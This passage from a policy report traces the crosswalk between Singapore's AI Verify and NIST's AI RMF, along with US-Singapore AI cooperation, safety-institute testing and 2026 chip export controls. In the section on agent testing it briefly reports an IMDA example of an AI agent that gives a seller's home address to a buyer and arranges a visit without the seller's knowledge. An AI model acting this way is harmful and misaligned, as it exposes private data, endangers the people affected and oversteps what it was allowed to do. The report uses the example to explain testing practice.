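The US side of the crosswalk may change too. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove from the AI RMF references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST still described the revised version as in progress. The original wording remained in use. INCITS's *ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF Crosswalk* (2025), by a US standards committee, appeared on NIST's page three weeks after the instruction and used the old text of GOVERN 3.

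GOVERN 3, the category on diversity, is the most exposed to revision. NIST could delete it, reword it, or keep only GOVERN 3.2, the part on human oversight of AI. Deleting it would do little damage to the 2023 match, because all 11 process checks in its row also appear in other rows. For example, a company that consults people with disabilities about fairness could still file the evidence under GOVERN 5, on engagement with relevant outside actors. The US instruction does not bind IMDA, so AI Verify could keep its fairness checks whatever NIST decides.

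The 2025 crosswalk is even less likely to be affected on this point, because its only GOVERN 3 actions are under GOVERN 3.2. The effect of changes on the other two topics is harder to predict. For example, four actions on environmental impact match AI Verify's item 11.1.1, but the instruction concerns climate change in the AI RMF itself, and NIST may or may not carry the changes over to the Profile.

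Renumbering would be a bigger problem than deletion. If GOVERN 4 became GOVERN 3, the US labels would mislead readers just as the Singapore labels already do. NIST could avoid this by leaving a gap in the numbering.

According to the lawyer Dickey in *AI by any other name?* (2026), a White House order of 29 September 2026 also directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. Dickey writes that existing documents can stay as they are and that the legal definition has not changed.

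### Agent testing and accredited testers

In October 2026 IMDA announced a guide to testing AI agents, systems that can use tools and carry out tasks for a user. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that testers following the guide examine what an agent does throughout a task, as well as its final output. In one IMDA example, an agent gave a seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. A tester who read only the agent's closing message could miss this.

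The guide draws partly on a testing programme that the AI Verify Foundation (2025) limited to technical testing, excluding process governance. Singapore's newest work is therefore in the area that the crosswalks cover least. The first crosswalk includes no technical tests, and the second lists them beside only 11 actions. A company that tests an agent with the guide would have to decide for itself where the results belong in the AI RMF.

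The other relevant measure was a scheme to accredit outside testing firms, with five in the first group. This could make AI Verify results more convincing to a US customer, who would otherwise have to trust a company's tests of its own system. However, accreditation lasts one year and covers only specific kinds of testing. It applies to the tester, not the AI system, so a company that hires an accredited firm gets better evidence for its AI RMF programme but no certificate of conformity.

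## What part has the crosswalk played in US–Singapore cooperation on AI?

The crosswalk started as a small part of an economic partnership. In October 2021 Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's trade minister, and Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, signed a memorandum on the US–Singapore Partnership for Growth and Innovation, which covers the digital economy, clean energy, advanced manufacturing and healthcare. In March 2022, when Singapore's prime minister visited the US, the two governments announced a plan to align their AI frameworks. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *New Collaboration Under the U.S.-Singapore Partnership for Growth and Innovation* (2022), the department and IMDA would hold mapping exercises and workshops with companies from both countries.

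At that point neither agency had a finished framework to map. IMDA launched AI Verify two months later, and NIST published version 1.0 of the AI RMF eight months after that. The Future of Privacy Forum's insiders date the agencies' joint work from the release of AI Verify. This early contact gave each agency a chance to influence the other's text, but the first versions show few signs of influence. The clearest borrowing is in the 2025 edition of AI Verify, where IMDA used NIST's wording.

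The US and Singapore discussed AI cooperation again on 8 June 2023, at the partnership's second annual dialogue, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted US-Singapore Partnership for Growth and Innovation statement*. The crosswalk was ready four months later.

### The October 2023 Dialogue

Sources give three dates for the crosswalk: 10 October 2023 in NIST's list, 12 October on the document itself, and 13 October in Singapore's announcement. The last two are consistent, because the governments presented the crosswalk in Washington on 12 October and Singapore is 12 hours ahead. The time difference cannot explain 10 October, which may be the day NIST finished the file. The best date to cite is 12 October, because it is the date of both the document and the event.

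That event was the first US–Singapore Dialogue on Critical and Emerging Technologies, a forum covering six areas, including AI, biotechnology, defence and quantum technology. Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Advisor, chaired it with Seth Center, who stood in for the Secretary of State. Their Singaporean counterparts were Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, and Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for IMDA. The director of NIST and the chief executive of IMDA also attended, according to a White House fact sheet, Biden's *Upgrading the U.S.-Singapore Strategic Technology Partnership* (2023).

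The joint statement in Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue* (2023) mentions the crosswalk in half a sentence. The governments "welcome the completion of a mapping exercise" and then turn to their plans. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, calls the frameworks interoperable and the mapping a first in its release, but the joint statement includes neither description.

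The two countries also planned more ambitious cooperation than the crosswalk, including an AI Governance Group in which officials would share information and develop common principles. The US National Science Foundation and AI Singapore, a national research programme, would expand their joint research on AI safety and security. The White House also mentioned "reciprocal certification programs" for AI professionals. These would have gone further towards mutual recognition than anything in the crosswalk, though for people rather than AI systems.

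Teo and Don Graves, the US Deputy Secretary of Commerce, then chaired a roundtable with 13 developers and users of AI. Six were American: Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Splunk. The seven from Singapore were AvePoint, CorgiAI, Grab, Nium, Resaro.ai, ST Engineering and the AI Verify Foundation, which had a stake in the discussion because it oversees AI Verify.

According to MDDI, the participants wanted governments to reduce the fragmentation of AI frameworks and standards, and to include a representative range of countries and companies in that work. They welcomed the prospect of international standards, secure cross-border data flows, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out new technology under a regulator's supervision. The crosswalk addresses only the fragmentation of frameworks, and it covers just two frameworks.

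The two governments went further on data flows than on AI. In April 2024, IMDA and the Commerce Department, as members of an international privacy forum, set up a system through which companies can demonstrate that they comply with shared privacy standards. The governments announced it in the *Ministerial Joint Statement on Partnership for Growth and Innovation Ministerial Meeting* (Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry, 2024). Companies have no equivalent way to demonstrate compliance with AI Verify and the AI RMF together.

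### What the governments announced and what they did

The record on the main commitments is mixed:

| Commitment | Announced | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for digital economic cooperation | October 2023 | The governments concluded it by the end of July 2024 |
| AI Governance Group | October 2023 | Both governments cited its "ongoing work" in June 2024, but gave no details |
| Research funding by the National Science Foundation and AI Singapore | October 2023 | The governments were still "exploring" joint grant calls in July 2024 |
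| Reciprocal certification of AI professionals | October 2023 | It is missing from the June and July 2024 fact sheets |
| Crosswalk for generative AI | June 2024 | IMDA released it in May 2025 |
| Collaboration between AI safety institutes | June 2024 | The institutes led a joint test with the UK in November 2024 |
| Third Dialogue, in the US in 2025 | July 2024 | There is no sign that it took place |

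Both governments published the June 2024 commitments in a fact sheet, which Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information released as *US Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The fact sheet also lists principles that AI governance should take into account. The list includes all eleven of AI Verify's principles, including reproducibility, which is not one of NIST's trustworthy characteristics. The main change is that NIST's term "human-AI configuration" replaces "human agency and oversight". The mapping may have made such a list easier to agree on, since officials had already compared the two vocabularies.

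The second Dialogue took place in Singapore on 31 July 2024. *Second U.S. - Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that NIST and IMDA would extend their mapping to generative AI. They would also explore aligning their benchmarks and their guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Scientists from the two safety institutes would meet that September to choose projects. The *U.S. - Singapore Digital Economic Cooperation Roadmap* (2024) adds that testing should support the aims of governance frameworks, including the AI RMF.

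The AI Governance Group is the hardest commitment to trace. In October 2023 the governments said they "intended" to launch it, and by June 2024 they described it as established. They did not say who belonged to it, when it had met or what it had produced, and the July fact sheet does not mention it. The group may have done useful work in private or been little more than a name for existing contacts between officials.

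There is much better evidence of cooperation between the safety institutes. In November 2024, experts from the US, UK and Singapore institutes led the first joint test by an international network of such institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, on academic knowledge, whether it invented facts, and its abilities in several languages. The test showed that small differences in method can change the results, according to NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch (2024). A crosswalk can't solve this problem, because two agencies may agree that an AI Verify test corresponds to a NIST action and still get different scores when they run it.

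After the US administration changed in January 2025, Singapore continued this work mainly with other partners. In February it announced a joint testing report with Japan (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, 2025). The network's third exercise, in July 2025 (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025), covered AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names participants from eight countries and the European Commission, but none from the US.

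The US stayed in the network, however. Members changed its name and mandate in San Diego in December 2025, dropping "safety" in favour of measurement and evaluation, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Both countries were still members when the network met in Seoul in 2026. Its first best-practice guide builds on a NIST publication, and Singapore's institute contributed an article on how to test whole AI systems rather than models alone, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Technical cooperation between the two countries has therefore continued, but mostly as part of a larger group.

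The generative AI crosswalk is the clearest bilateral result since January 2025. The AI Verify Foundation described it as the product of "continued collaboration" with NIST and as evidence of the two countries' shared commitment to cooperate. The crosswalk fulfilled a promise made under the previous US administration, so it shows that NIST and IMDA could finish a project after the administration changed, but it is weaker evidence that the new administration wanted to start similar projects.

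### Was it the first of its kind?

MDDI called the crosswalk the first joint mapping that either government had completed with another government, and the US agreed to similar wording in the June 2024 ministerial statement. Friel and Naylor, lawyers writing for Squire Patton Boggs, incorrectly turned this into "the world's first ever interoperable AI Governance framework". The crosswalk links two frameworks and did not create a new one, and the governments had claimed a first only for themselves.

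The official version looks correct, at least for the US side. NIST's list includes an earlier document, from January 2023, that relates the AI RMF to the EU's proposed AI Act and the OECD's recommendation on AI. NIST is its only listed provider, so it was not a joint mapping with another government. The crosswalks with national frameworks are these:

| Date on NIST's list | Framework matched to NIST's | Listed provider |
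|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2023 | Singapore's AI Verify | NIST |
| 29 April 2024 | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business (terminology) | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| 17 September 2024 | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business (concepts) | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| 23 December 2024 | South Korea's Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI | TTA, a Korean standards body |
| 28 May 2025 | Singapore's AI Verify (generative AI) | Singapore / IMDA |

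The provider column lists NIST only for the first crosswalk. This could mean that NIST gave later crosswalks less official backing, but the column may only record who sent in the file. The titles of the Japanese documents include NIST's name, and the AI Verify Foundation credits NIST with a part in the 2025 table, so the provider column does not establish that IMDA wrote that table alone.

The Future of Privacy Forum argued in 2023 that the crosswalk was a model for others, and that its practical relevance to organisations in both countries "cannot be overstated". The first claim has held up fairly well, as two more Asian countries had crosswalks with NIST within 15 months, but they may not have copied Singapore. NIST had been publishing crosswalks since January 2023, and Japan's institute used a different method, comparing terms first and concepts five months later.

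A limit of this model, which becomes more obvious as the list grows, is that each table connects a national framework to NIST's. A company that wants to get from Singapore's framework to Japan's therefore has to go through the American one. Suppose it has evidence for AI Verify's item 1.2.4, on consulting end users early. The 2023 crosswalk places that item under 11 NIST categories, so the company would have to look up whatever the Japanese guidelines have for all 11, and much of it would have nothing to do with consulting users. Loose matches that are tolerable in a single table get worse when a company chains two together.

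The second half of the forum's judgement is much harder to defend, given the lack of evidence that companies saved money. A more modest reading is that the crosswalk was a small technical product with diplomatic value. The ministers' June 2024 statement supports this reading. It listed the crosswalk among "significant and tangible outcomes" that the Dialogue had accelerated, although NIST and IMDA had finished it before the Dialogue first met. The Dialogue gained more from the crosswalk than it contributed, because the ministers could announce a finished product alongside a long list of intentions.

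### Chips and data centres in 2026

By late 2026 the main AI issue between the two governments was access to American chips. The change was already visible on 12 December 2025, when Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration at a US-led summit in Washington. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes it as an agreement to build secure technology supply chains. In the *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information stressed that the declaration was non-binding.

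US officials seem to have had a stricter view. CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) reported in August that a draft American letter described signing as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". The following month, CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reported that Singapore was still considering an invitation to join an AI cooperation organisation proposed by China. The crosswalk never required such a choice, so Singapore could match AI Verify to NIST's framework and remain free to work with anyone else.

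Teo returned to Washington on 12 and 13 November 2026 and met Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, and Christopher Landau, the Deputy Secretary of State. She and Landau discussed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company under investigation over its server purchases. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry had just complained that it was getting little American help with the case. Landau and Teo also discussed using Singapore's 2027 chairmanship of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, to advance shared digital priorities.

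Within days the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries. It considered Singapore one of several places with a "higher-than-normal" risk that chips would end up in China. On 17 November, Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, and they agreed to work out practical arrangements for continued access, according to CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026).

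Talk of shared standards has continued, but it now concerns data centres. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that the US wanted Singapore "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", as reported in Garekar's *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (2026). He added that officials needed to know who could use a chip remotely, as well as where it was. AI Verify and the AI RMF are of little use for this, since a company can fully document its model's fairness and safety without identifying who rents computing power in the same building. If the two countries write a data centre standard, they will need new requirements, and probably stronger checks than a company's own report.
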